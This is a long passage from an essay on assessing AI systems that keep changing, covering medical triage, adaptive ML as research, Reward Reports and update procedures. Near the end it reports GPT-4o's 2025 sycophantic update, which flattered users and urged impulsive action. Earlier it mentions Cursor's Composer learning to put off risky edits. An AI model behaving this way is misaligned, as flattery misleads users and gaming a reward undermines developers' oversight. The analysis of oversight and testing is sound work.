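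They use "practice" more loosely than MacIntyre does, for the everyday work in which people come to understand what responsible AI requires. They divide this work into four moments, and an ethical concern can get lost at any of them:

- *Perception* is recognising that there is a problem. When the interviewers asked someone with investigative experience whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the person had little to say.
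- *Judgement* is deciding how much the problem matters. A manager of software for assessing supply chains said that most companies don't care about exploitation and that revenue has to come first.
- *Situated action* is doing something about it. A researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts.
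- *Socio-technical materialisation* is building the response into the system and keeping it there. One team assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so its support chatbot has no accounts, resets after two idle hours and includes a quick-exit button.

The study relies on what people said about their work, and it includes no survivors or exploited workers. Fourteen interviews can't establish how often concerns get lost, but they reveal ethical decisions that inspecting the finished product could miss. One team built a screening tool for workers and decided not to collect photographs because of the risk to the workers, although frontline staff wanted them. The tool later expanded to other countries, and the team adapted its questions, languages and assessment frameworks. Do-Ngoc and Carmel ask whose knowledge informs these changes. A new team might mistake the lack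 of photographs for an oversight and start collecting them in an update.

### Unjust practices

A practice can have high standards and still be unjust. In the 2019 study, enrolment in the extra-care programme depended partly on doctors' judgement, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. MacIntyre also holds that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods, a view that could easily become an excuse for ignoring patients.

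MacIntyre's partial reply is that people cannot achieve a practice's internal goods without justice, courage and honesty, and that the practice's standards are open to criticism. But most of MacIntyre's examples concern justice between participants, such as a professor's duty to grade every student on merit. Doctors could be fair to one another and still neglect poor patients.

It seems better to separate the unit being assessed from the standard used to judge it. An assessor can judge medicine as a practice without relying only on medicine's own standards. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that social systems produce the moral properties of algorithms, and uses justice as a standard for evaluating the practices that make up AI. Nussbaum's central capabilities could also serve as a standard, since they apply to patients as much as to doctors. The drawback is that the practice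 view is then no longer sufficient on its own. Ratti calls judging by a general moral standard "ethics and AI", and accepts that a study of practices usually needs a framework from moral philosophy, political theory or the social sciences.

### Practices that change or divide

AI can change the standards people use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's younger doctors have always worked with triage software and come to think that good triage means agreeing with it. They would then approve of almost any version of the software.

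Standards can change without anything having gone wrong. MacIntyre points out that painting has never had a fixed goal. Medieval painters of saints did not aim for a likeness, some fifteenth-century Flemish painters did, and Rembrandt combined the two traditions. An assessor can ask whether a new standard caught on because it helps doctors care for patients or because it saves the hospital money. The hospital could also have doctors triage some patients without the software, so that someone can still tell when it is wrong.

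Members of a practice can also disagree about its goods. The people behind the support chatbot avoided keeping data that could expose a user to an abuser. Another of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who develops investigative technology, wanted to use as much traceable data as possible and saw strict protection of it as a hindrance. Both wanted to stop trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four *moral economies*, or shared ideas of what counts as good work, which centre on protecting the affected person, uncovering hidden exploitation, managing companies' risks, and representing people properly in data. Some interviewees drew on several.

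If criminal investigation and survivor support are different practices with a common cause, someone has to decide where each practice ends. *Moral education at work* calls such difficulties "scope problems" and defends an elastic concept of a practice that can include profitable work. An elastic concept is easier to apply but leaves more to the assessor's discretion.

A more convincing reply is that argument about goods is a normal part of a practice. Historians disagree about what good history is but still share a practice. An assessor can insist that decision-makers record which concerns they considered, whose interests they put first and why, without having to settle the dispute about traceable data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend this kind of record.

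### Whether the view can decide on an update

Finding that note-taking software is making family doctors worse listeners would not show that this week's version is worse than last week's, or that the developer should withhold it. Ratti concedes that the ethics of AI may succeed as analysis without producing better systems. Nobody is in charge of medicine as a whole, so it may be unclear who should act on the finding. There are also few ready-made tests for some of the values at stake. *Measuring What Matters* found that dignity and responsibility are underrepresented among existing measures.

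Conversion factors can help assess some updates. If a new version of a symptom checker replaces typed answers with a video call, patients will need a camera, a good connection and somewhere private to talk. A clinic can find out how many of its patients lack these. If a fifth of them do, it can release the update but keep the typed version available.

Slower effects, such as the decline in listening, are harder to attribute to any one release. A professional body could set conditions for every version, such as requiring that a doctor be able to check the software's notes before the patient leaves. The developer would still have to test each version against those conditions, so the practice can supply a standard for updates but cannot replace assessing the artifact.

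### The practice view of the triage system

The triage system's accuracy stayed stable, so the updates did not obviously make doctors worse at deciding whom to treat first. But emergency medicine also involves giving families an honest reason for a decision, and the new explanations did not help doctors do that.

The provider's fairness constraints were supposed to reduce disparities between age groups. That may conflict with the aim of saving as many years of life as possible, which tends to favour younger patients because they usually have more years left. How to balance these aims depends partly on what emergency medicine is for, and the provider decided this through a series of overnight updates. Even if the balance is good, the choice was not the provider's to make unless doctors and patients had a say, and the hospital should not keep the constraints without consulting them.

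This verdict applies to every institution that received the same constraints, whatever its own engineers did. It would no longer hold if the profession debated the question with patients and adopted the same balance, even if nobody changed the software.

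## AI understood as a process

The process view starts with change, whereas the earlier views start with something that exists, such as a hiring tool, a welfare office or a profession, and then turn to how it has changed. In the process view, AI is a course of events, and both "the AI" and the people who use it take shape within those events.

### Things and becoming

Most Western philosophers since Aristotle have taken things as basic and thought of events as what happens to them, a position called *substance metaphysics*. Process philosophers think activity is basic. A gas flame, for example, looks like a small blue object, but it consists of burning and stops existing when the burning stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy*, these philosophers accept that the world contains stable things, but regard their stability as the regular behaviour of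 ongoing activity.

Alfred North Whitehead held that the basic units of reality are brief events. Each event combines information from earlier events and becomes information for later ones, and a lasting object is a pattern that these events repeat. Cursor's Composer loosely resembles this, since each version learns from users' responses to the last one, and users' responses to it then train the next.

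Henri Bergson distinguished the time that clocks measure from *duration*, which is time as people live through it. A clock divides an hour in a hospital waiting room into sixty equal minutes, but the person waiting experiences one continuous stretch, in which worry from the first half hour affects how the second feels. Bergson thought people misunderstand change when they cut it into separate states, much as no single frame of a film contains movement. Gilbert Simondon, a later French philosopher, treated the individual as "an ongoing becoming", and *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) uses this idea to examine how intelligent agents form.

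### Coeckelbergh's case

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied these ideas to AI in 2021. Suppose an assessor writes that "the AI" treated men and women equally at time 1 and favoured men at time 2. The assessor is assuming that a single thing was there both times, and is treating the two times as points on a line, which leaves out whatever happened in between.

Coeckelbergh also argues that AI cannot be separated from the activities that produce it, and says it is more like a cake than the mixer used to make one. People collect data, build a model and interpret the results, and they bring their own experience to every step. In Coeckelbergh's view, nobody can say what the AI is before or outside this process.

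The process also shapes the people involved. A shopper may start out believing they make up their own mind. A website learns from their purchases, recommends more, and learns from what they buy next, until they become a consumer the company can steer. They can resist, but that starts a new process, which may or may not end differently.

### Three relations between AI and time

Coeckelbergh calls the first relation "the time of AI", meaning the stories people tell about AI. One popular story is that machines will soon surpass human beings and take over. An investor who believes it may see each new model as a step toward that future and fund the next one, so the story affects what gets built. Stories can also be personal. If a system fails to recognise a woman's face, she may see this as one more example of her society's racism, and no error rate would reveal that meaning. Coeckelbergh takes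 this interest in stories from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that a plot turns characters, motives and events into a meaningful whole.

The second relation, "AI in time", is the work of developing and using AI. A project plan divides this work into steps with deadlines, but the people doing it also live through it, so the work combines clock time and duration.

The third, "AI-time", is the way AI links people's past, present and future, which is why Coeckelbergh calls AI a "time machine". For example, hiring software that learns from old job interviews can carry the earlier interviewers' prejudices into this year's decisions, and so affect who works at the company in ten years.

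Crime predictions can also be self-defeating. Suppose software predicts 50 burglaries in a district next month, the police send extra patrols, and only 30 happen. The prediction was 20 too high, but the patrols may have prevented those 20 burglaries. If the developer retrains the software on the lower figure, the police may send the patrols elsewhere, and burglaries may return to 50. A single month therefore can't show how well the software and patrols work together. Coeckelbergh accepts that less crime is good, but adds that residents may feel targeted and connect the patrols with a history of discrimination. The same software can therefore have different moral meanings in countries with different histories.

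Coeckelbergh goes further and calls AI a "co-narrator" of people's lives, while conceding that it has no intentions and does not make sense of anything. Unlike a flood, which changes how people's lives go without narrating them, software can describe people. For example, it can label a prisoner "high risk", and a parole board may then repeat the description.

### Judging a history and its direction

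Suppose two hiring tools each shortlist 40% of qualified women and 50% of qualified men. Two years ago both shortlisted 50% of qualified men, but the first tool shortlisted 30% of qualified women and the second shortlisted 50%. A test today would find the same gap in both, but an assessor who knew their histories would worry much more about the second, because its gap is new and may still be growing.

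The assessor would also ask how the system is changing people. Recruiters may stop reading applications, and applicants who keep getting rejected may stop applying for senior jobs. The practice view covers the recruiters, because they have professional standards that could erode, but it is less useful for a shopper or a prisoner. Coeckelbergh also wants people affected by AI to contribute their stories while it is being developed, because criticism in the media or a legal right of reply usually comes too late.

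An AI system can keep changing in one direction without getting better. If a video site keeps whichever version holds viewers' attention longest, a version's survival shows only that it is good at holding attention. Some process philosophers believe that nature tends towards progress, partly because the arrangements that last are generally better than those they replace, but it would be a mistake to assume this about software.

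### Does change require process metaphysics?

A paediatrician who measures a child's height twice a year is also judging how it changes over time. A child who was of average height at two but is shorter than almost all other four-year-olds at four may be ill, although neither measurement alone would show this. The judgement requires dated measurements, but the paediatrician can make it without believing that the child is a process.

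Steward (2020), in *Substances, Agents and Processes*, defends the view that organisms are things against the philosophers John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson, who argue that they are processes. One of their arguments is that an organism must keep working to exist. An animal falls apart without food, while a car stays in one piece without fuel. Steward replies that things were never supposed to be static. Aristotle's main examples of things were animals, which can replace all their matter over time. Dupré and Nicholson also doubt that a tadpole and the frog it becomes share any interesting property. Steward answers that the two don't need to share one, because the tadpole becomes the frog through gradual, continuous changes that follow a pattern seen in other frogs.

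The argument from animals' need for food is weaker when applied to AI, because a model stored on a disk survives a power cut. Steward's reply about frogs is also harder to apply, because AI systems, like bicycles, have no natural life cycle. A version history can usually replace the life cycle here, since it shows which measurements belong on the same chart.

The claim that AI cannot be separated from the activities that produce it seems too strong. Someone can take a cake to another town and test it for nuts without seeing it baked. Likewise, a company can send copies of a model to twelve hospitals whose staff have never met the people who collected the data. Coeckelbergh could reply that each copy enters a new process. That may explain why the copies have different effects, but all twelve hospitals still have the same model. Studying how a model was made is useful mainly for finding out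 how a fault got into it and whether the next model will have the same fault.

One can also believe in both things and processes, as Wiggins (2016) does in *Activity, Process, Continuant, Substance, Organism*. Flores Valdivia, Nuño de la Rosa García and Triviño Alonso show in *Between Substances and Processes* how much the two camps overlap. Some philosophers in each camp hold that whatever lasts is wholly present at every moment, while others hold that it has parts in time, as a football match has two halves. Coeckelbergh's complaint about time 1 and time 2 therefore also applies to process philosophers who see a process as a series of stages.

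Assessors can accept Coeckelbergh's advice without accepting the metaphysics, but the metaphysics may still help them notice things. For example, someone who thinks in terms of duration is more likely to ask patients what a wait was like as well as how long it lasted. The dissertation *Process-Oriented AI* similarly uses Whitehead's philosophy to look for new ways to design AI, whose biases often perpetuate old injustices.

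We can assess the procedure for changing an AI system, and decide whether regulators should control updates, without settling whether the system is a thing or a process. A regulator who believes that AI systems are things can still require checks on every update, just as building inspectors return to the same lift every year. A process philosopher could oppose those checks because they cost too much.

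### Telling one process from another

Comparing two processes, or stopping one, requires knowing where each begins and ends, which can be difficult. We can ask how much rain fell last week, but it is less clear how many rains there were. Some process philosophers conclude that processes are like water, which people can measure but not count. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that identifying anything again ultimately depends on things with material bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can distinguish one trickle of water from another and recognise it when it starts again, but still lists the individuation of processes among the field's open challenges.

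Flores Valdivia and colleagues group the proposed criteria into families. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital replaces its triage system with a rival company's product, which the staff use in the same way:

- On a causal criterion, a process continues as long as its earlier stages bring about its later ones. The old product's training has ended, but the doctors' habits carry over.
- On a functional criterion, the process continues because the new product does the same job.
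- On a formal criterion, it continues if the pattern of activity does, as a hurricane can remain the same storm while it grows. If both products rank older patients too low, that pattern has continued.
- On a part-whole criterion, a process is made up of its stages, so the answer depends on whether the stages before and after the replacement belong to one whole.

The best criterion depends on the assessor's purpose. Finding out who introduced a fault requires tracing causes. But if a court wants to protect older patients, an order to stop updating the old product will achieve little when the new one has the same fault. The order should describe the pattern the court wants to end, whichever product shows it.

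Steward points out that philosophers who believe in things, like those who believe in processes, have to explain what makes something the same from one moment to the next, and that both can appeal to continuity. Austin (2020), in *Organisms, activity and being*, uses this similarity to argue that process philosophy depends on the principles it claims to replace. Flores Valdivia and colleagues reply that identifying a process by its path through time is a distinctive contribution.

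The choice of starting date can also change whether a system appears to be getting better or worse. Suppose a triage system wrongly gives low priority to 10% of seriously ill older patients in January, 6% in April and 8% in July. By July it has improved since January but got worse since April, so a provider and a critic could each choose the comparison that supports their case. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on the dates and the measure before anyone sees the figures, and by reporting all three results.

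### Who can act on the verdict

Calling a process unjust is of little use unless the criticism reaches someone who can do something about it. Steward argues that agency requires an agent, a whole animal that starts and directs changes in itself, and doubts that a set of processes could do this. Coeckelbergh avoids calling AI an agent and assigns responsibility to the people who decide which data to collect and how to model it. They could decide differently, even though they don't fully control the outcome.

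This answer is in some tension with the claim that people also emerge from the process. If developing AI has taught data scientists to see only statistics, it may seem unfair to blame them for what they overlook. But they are still responsible for their work, just as a carpenter whose habits come from an apprenticeship is responsible for a chair that collapses. Anyone judging the process does, however, have to identify who made particular decisions, such as choosing the old interviews as training data or approving the next round of retraining.

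Coeckelbergh's later book, *Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence* (2023), addresses more fully what makes a process good. It combines process philosophy and narrative theory with the idea of *technoperformance*, according to which people and digital technologies shape time together, as performers do. According to a review by Peloušek (2024), the book moves away from an ethics of individual virtue, looks for occasions that give people a good time together, and argues that making time is political. These ideas are more useful for judging a process than for identifying its boundaries. For example, an assessor could ask whose time a system saves and who has to wait instead.

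### The process view of the triage system

The triage system's accuracy stayed stable throughout the month of updates, so a test on any one night might have found nothing wrong. The history over the whole month is much worse, above all because doctors who should have been able to give families a reason were left with a result they could not explain.

The system may also have influenced the data used to retrain it. Patients it ranked as low priority waited longer, and some may have become sicker while they waited. An assessor should check whether the model learned to treat the effects of those delays as effects of the disease.

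On the process view, the month of updates went in a bad direction, and the hospital and the provider should make no further changes until they have worked with clinicians and patients' families to reconstruct those updates. This verdict, like the one on the sociotechnical system, covers only this hospital. The investigators would have to test each night's stored version in turn to find out when the explanations stopped being useful.

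## The procedure for changing a system as the unit

Investigators can test each night's version of the triage system only if someone kept copies. Whether anyone did depends on the procedure for changing the system, which an assessor can judge separately from the versions it produces.

Cursor's Composer shows why an assessor might choose the procedure as the unit. Cursor can release a new version every few hours, so a verdict on one version could be out of date before an outside assessor had finished writing it. The procedure for producing versions changes much less often, and a verdict on it can also cover future versions.

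An assessor would want to know five things about a procedure:

- *What triggers a change.* A fall in accuracy for older patients is a better reason than a competitor's product launch.
- *Who authorises it.* This should be someone who is free to refuse and does not earn a bonus for releasing on time.
- *What people test.* They should include things that the change was not supposed to affect.
- *Who hears about it.* Doctors who rely on a system need to know that it has changed, and how.
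- *How people can reverse it.* Going back should need less permission than going forward. If a new version starts giving dangerous advice at two in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to restore yesterday's without calling a meeting.

### Whether learning from patients is research

Medicine already has strict rules for research, which uses today's patients to improve future care. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) argues that those rules should apply by default to medical AI that keeps learning after release.

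They start from the Belmont Report, an influential American document from the 1970s on protecting research subjects. It defines clinical practice as what doctors do solely for the good of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. The distinction matters morally because a researcher may have reasons to do things that are not best for the patient.

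Developers do research when they first train a medical model on patients' data, and learning after release is the same activity with newer data. This later learning also does little for the patients who supply the data. If software reads a woman's X-ray on Monday and learns from it that night, the learning does not change her diagnosis, though it may help people who have X-rays on Tuesday.

Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only for the person who uses it, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one patient's epileptic seizures. This learning is treatment, but it stops being only treatment if the manufacturer uses what the implant learned to improve other people's implants.

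Learning also gives manufacturers a new reason to encourage use of their product where a patient does not need it, because the product improves as more people use it. This reason is stronger when the patient has a rare condition and unusually valuable data. Manufacturers may also have a reason to exclude patients who would benefit.

Continued learning carries its own risks, since a system can pick up false associations or overwrite earlier learning. Even an improvement can do harm, because a doctor who has learned to distrust a system's warnings may keep ignoring them after they become reliable. Patients might also have to undergo extra tests to supply data, though Sparrow and colleagues admit that this worry is somewhat speculative.

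A hospital could call the learning "quality improvement" instead of research. Quality improvement often escapes research review, and the label is fairly plausible if the system learns only from one hospital's patients in order to treat them better. The hospital could also compare the learning to surgical innovation, where a surgeon tries a new technique hoping it will be better for this patient, and where a proper trial might require sham operations. This comparison is weak because patients usually benefit no more from a system that learns than from one that doesn't, and testing software doesn't require sham surgery.

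If the learning is research, an ethics board has to review it, and patients would ordinarily have to give written consent. The board could waive consent, accept oral consent, or treat consent to the system's use as covering the learning. Sparrow and colleagues think boards will have to decide this case by case until there is more experience. Pooled learning is the hardest to approve, because patients for whom the shared model works badly would have taken part in research that worsened care for people like them. One compromise is to let a few devices learn under research rules and then install the result in the rest.

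### The replies

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies. Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, summarises the one by Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital. Weiss would treat an adaptive system as another kind of learning healthcare provider and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees.

The argument that an AI system's learning counts as research has a gap. Trainee surgeons learn from every operation, and most of the benefit goes to later patients, yet nobody asks an ethics board to approve their training. So helping later patients can't be enough to make learning count as research. Sparrow and colleagues could answer that a trainee's skill stays with one person, whereas a manufacturer can sell what a model has learned to hundreds of hospitals. That is a good reason for stricter oversight,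 but it is about scale and money, so it would apply whether or not we call the learning research.

Supervision has limits too, because a doctor who supervises a system that changed last night doesn't know which of its answers to check. Supervising trainees is easier because a senior doctor can ask them to explain themselves and gets to know their weaknesses over several years.

Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, reject the research label but agree that these models need new regulatory solutions. Another reply, *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024), has the subtitle "Does the Cure Fit the Disease?" Research review may fit poorly in practice, because ethics boards are used to studies with a protocol and an end date. If a system retrained every night, a board that met monthly would face about thirty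 new versions at each meeting. It could cope only by approving the procedure for changing the system, including the limits on what may change and the results that would stop the learning. So even people who disagree about the label have reason to assess the procedure, and to want someone independent of the manufacturer to approve it.

### Twelve small losses

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an update can improve a medical AI device and still bring new problems. Most procedures therefore compare versions, and the choice of versions matters a great deal.

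Suppose a provider may release an update if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. The provider updates its system every month for a year, and each update uses the whole allowance:

| Version | Accuracy | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
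| Update 6 | 84% | 1 point | 6 points |
| Update 12 | 78% | 1 point | 12 points |

Every update passes, but the system now makes 220 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of 100. If the provider had to compare each update with the original, it could not release update 2. This rule avoids the problem that small tolerances cause for identity, because it determines only which versions the provider may release, not whether they are the same system.

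Comparing an update with a fixed baseline can mislead when the patients change. Suppose the original version scored 90% on last year's patients but would score 84% on this year's, and an update scores 87% on this year's. The update is three points better than the original on the same patients, but it would look three points worse if its 87% were compared with the original's 90%. The provider should therefore run both versions on both sets of patients, which requires keeping the old version and the old data. If the update scores 88% on last year's patients, it has lost two points on a kind of case that may come back, for example when an outbreak ends. The FDA describes its research programme on such comparisons in *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*.

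The original version can also become too low a baseline. If the fifth update had reached 94%, a comparison with the original would still let later updates fall to 89%. An assessor can raise the baseline once an improvement has been confirmed on fresh cases, but lowering it should require a new assessment.

### Reward Reports

Accuracy is only one thing a developer might try to improve. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, and the choice of reward largely determines how it behaves. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers write down what they reward and why, and keep revising the document after release. The reports are meant for any system that people repeatedly retrain or that reacts to its own effects, whatever the training method.

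Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports as a complement to model cards and to datasheets, which describe the training data. Neither model cards nor datasheets document the goal of the training.

Publishing a new model card with every version would not fill this gap. A card doesn't record why the developers chose to use machine learning at all, or what evidence would change their minds. It also includes little about how a system affects the world it then learns from, as crime predictions do when they change where the police patrol.

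A Reward Report has six parts, which cover basic details, goals, affected people and institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Some of the entries would be particularly useful to an assessor:

- *Oversight metrics* are things that developers watch but do not reward. For Composer, one could be how often it edits code, since a fall in that rate is how staff noticed that it had learned to put off risky edits.
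- *Update triggers* are events that require developers to revisit the report early. A measure might cross a safety threshold, or a group of affected people might use a right to demand an audit.
- The *changelog* records each change, the reason for it, and what the developers have learned since the last report.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through users' feedback. Their report raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation.

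It is still unclear whether such reports reduce harm, because the paper gives worked examples rather than results from a trial. A company that writes its own report can also leave out whatever embarrasses it, so the right to demand an audit seems more valuable than any of the written entries. People can use that right when they don't believe the report.

### Meta-values and experiments

Most lists of values for AI concern what a system does. Van de Poel wants to add *meta-values*, which constrain how a system may change. The main candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. Designers should build them in so that the system cannot override them as it learns. For example, a scheduling agent might be able to revise its shift patterns but not delete its record of earlier ones.

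Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list. He thinks that what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change, so people should be able to revise those standards over time. The meta-values protect their ability to do so.

Some researchers would rather give AI systems moral reasoning of their own, so that they limit their own behavior. Van de Poel objects that nobody is close to building this, partly because nobody fully understands human moral abilities, and also that it might backfire, since complex systems built to control their surroundings have often produced more surprises. The first objection has become less persuasive as language models have improved at discussing moral problems, but the second still applies, because a system that can argue well about fairness can still learn the wrong things from its users.

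Engineers often make products safer by leaving people fewer choices. Some chainsaws will not run unless the user also presses a lock-out switch above the rear handle, which makes it hard to saw off a hand. Van de Poel approves of the switch but thinks AI systems generally need to leave people more room to intervene, even though some will misuse it.

None of this prevents every bad outcome, so van de Poel regards introducing AI into society as an experiment. He thinks we should ask whether a particular way of experimenting with a technology is acceptable, instead of deciding in advance whether the technology itself is acceptable. This extends to everyone what Sparrow and colleagues say about patients, but users of a shopping site or a chatbot generally lack the ethics board that may protect patients.

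### When the standard changes too

A fixed baseline protects people only while it measures the right thing. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) summarises an earlier paper, written with Olya Kudina, that explains how values can change. The earlier paper draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey and treats values as tools for dealing with moral problems, so a new kind of problem may need a new value.

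Sometimes people reinterpret a value for one situation only. When Google tested Glass, its smart glasses, some people were uncomfortable if anyone wore them at dinner, whether or not the glasses were recording. Privacy came to include a concern about shared space as well as information, but only in discussions of Glass.

In other cases the reinterpretation spreads. The internet began with an ideal of storing everything forever, but this harmed some people. One teacher, for example, lost a job over an old Facebook photo that included bottles of alcohol. Court cases against Google around 2014 helped establish a lasting "right to be forgotten". Occasionally a new value appears, as sustainability did from the 1980s. More recently, people began to demand explainability when machine learning made decisions hard to understand.

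A new value can make an old approval useless, as informed consent did for approvals of earlier medical experiments. But an assessor who follows the pragmatist account may be too quick to call a new standard a success when a problem goes away. Complaints about an unfair system can stop because it has become fair or because people have given up complaining, so the assessor has to ask the people who used to complain why they stopped.

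In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose that systems should revise some of their ethical standards while they run. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation law sets limits it must never cross, which they call "hard ethics". Within those limits, there are several defensible ways to balance good data against residents' privacy and the disturbance to wildlife, and the best balance may differ between a village and a nature reserve, or between the nesting season and winter. Designers would leave this balance, which they call "soft ethics", open and specify how the drone should learn people's preferences, detect conflicts, negotiate compromises and record its reasons.

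The paper sets out a research agenda but offers no concrete solution. It leaves open how to prevent manipulation and how to represent those who can't take part. A company that wanted more footage could send the drone hundreds of messages from invented residents who say they like being filmed, and the birds could not object. The boundary also depends on the law, which may permit a great deal that it shouldn't. For now, it seems safer for such a system to suggest new standards and for people to decide on them.

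### Standards that fit the product

Gilbert (2021) argues in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that designers cannot encode a fixed definition of the good in their tools, because new tools change the activities they enter. The concept of a jaywalker, for example, appeared only after cars had changed what roads were for. Gilbert concludes that people have to keep deliberating. But jaywalking is also a warning, because the new standard favored drivers by making pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way.

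The same can happen with AI, as when British police chiefs withdrew the stricter threshold for face matching after forces complained of losing leads. A company whose update fails a test is under similar pressure to decide that the test was too strict.

Sometimes an update fails because the test was too strict. One way to tell is to ask whether anyone would have wanted to change the test if the update had passed. To make self-serving changes harder, someone other than the developer should approve any new standard, preferably before seeing how the next version scores on it. The developer should then report how the old and new versions score on both the old and new standards, so that readers can tell whether the product improved or the test got easier.

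### Whether people can still change the system

Reversing an update restores the software but does not undo everything that followed. For example, a delivery company can return to its old shift schedule, but it cannot give its drivers back the nights they lost under the new one. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse a system's own development, because requiring them to reverse all its consequences would be unrealistic.

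Kuilman's Delft dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), explains why going back gets harder with time. It begins with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change a technology when it is new but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and difficult. Alternatives also disappear. Once antibiotics worked, researchers lost interest in using viruses to kill bacteria, and hospitals now face drug-resistant infections without that option ready.

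Kuilman adds that a technology can change how people see the world, until they can no longer imagine living without it. If we accept every such change in our values, we end up in moral relativism. Careful experiments help less than van de Poel might hope, because some harms appear only at scale. For example, a trial with a hundred cars would not have revealed the effect of a billion cars on the climate.

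Kuilman's remedies aim to keep alternatives available. Open standards would let people switch products as easily as they can switch email providers and still write to the same friends. A limit on the number of users would contain the damage, though Kuilman concedes that it could hide problems that appear only with many users. Designers could be held responsible for their products' effects for a fixed period. People who object to a technology also need effective ways to get it changed or removed.

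An assessor can ask a hospital how long it would take to replace its triage system, or to start working without one. If the answer is two years, the power to withdraw approval has little practical value, even if the rollback button works well.

### A sound procedure and a harmful system

The main objection to assessing the procedure for changing a system is that a wrongful system can have an excellent procedure. A government could test, log and if necessary reverse every update to a system for identifying dissidents, and the system would still be wrong. The objection also applies when nobody has bad intentions. The American software that chose patients for extra care predicted their costs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. If its maker had tested each update on how accurately it predicted costs, every version could have passed, and a fixed baseline would have kept the fault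 in place.

A good procedure would also have questioned the goal, as a Reward Report is supposed to do, and this would have improved the odds of a good outcome without guaranteeing one. A criminal trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant did it doesn't depend on the trial. In a lottery, by contrast, whoever wins a fair draw is the rightful winner. Changing an AI system is more like a trial, because whether an update harms patients doesn't depend on who approved it.

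The two verdicts can also differ when an update turns out well. A developer who releases an untested update that happens to work has still taken a risk with other people's safety, just as a driver who runs a red light has done wrong even if the road was empty.

A sound procedure for changing a system can help keep it acceptable, but can't make it acceptable in the first place. Someone first has to assess the system and its purpose directly. If they approve it, the procedure gives people a reason to extend that approval to later versions, as long as its tests cover whatever the approval relied on.

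### The procedure in the triage case

The hospital and the provider had a good reason to change the triage system, because the outbreak had changed the patient population. The rest of the procedure was poor. Apparently nobody had to approve the two sets of changes together, and the explanations still needed testing even though accuracy was stable.

Sparrow and colleagues' argument implies that retraining the model overnight on hospital data should be presumed to be research. The hospital could call it quality improvement if the results stayed there, but not if the provider used them to improve the versions it licensed to other institutions. An ethics board might well have waived consent, since patients arriving in an emergency can hardly read a consent form, but someone should still have asked the board.

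The hospital and the provider should stop updating the system until they have agreed who approves changes, what they will test besides accuracy, and how to reverse them. This would be true even if the month of updates had, by luck, made everything better. It also applies to any other hospital whose provider makes overnight changes in the same way, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

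## Whether findings about a model hold for the system in use

A hospital that handles updates carefully still has to rely on tests, and many ethical tests examine a model before anyone uses it. If their results reliably predicted what happened once the model was in use, an assessor could usually study the model alone. Judges and caseworkers would still matter, but the assessor would not need to visit a court or a welfare office to work out what the model would do when they used it.

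Several such predictions have failed, for different reasons. Some of these failures are reasons to test models better rather than to assess something larger than the model.

### An update that passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

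OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the model had generally done well on fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users.

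The A/B test ran in the real product with real users and still missed the problem, so testing the model instead of the system doesn't explain the failure. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The only warning came from a few experts who talked to the model. A sycophancy test on the model alone might well have caught the fault, and OpenAI later said it was adding such tests to its release process.

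Other details do show that narrow tests can miss problems. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A finding about one change therefore did not hold even for the model that combined them all. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. A test that starts every conversation without that memory would miss its effect.

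### What the available measures cover

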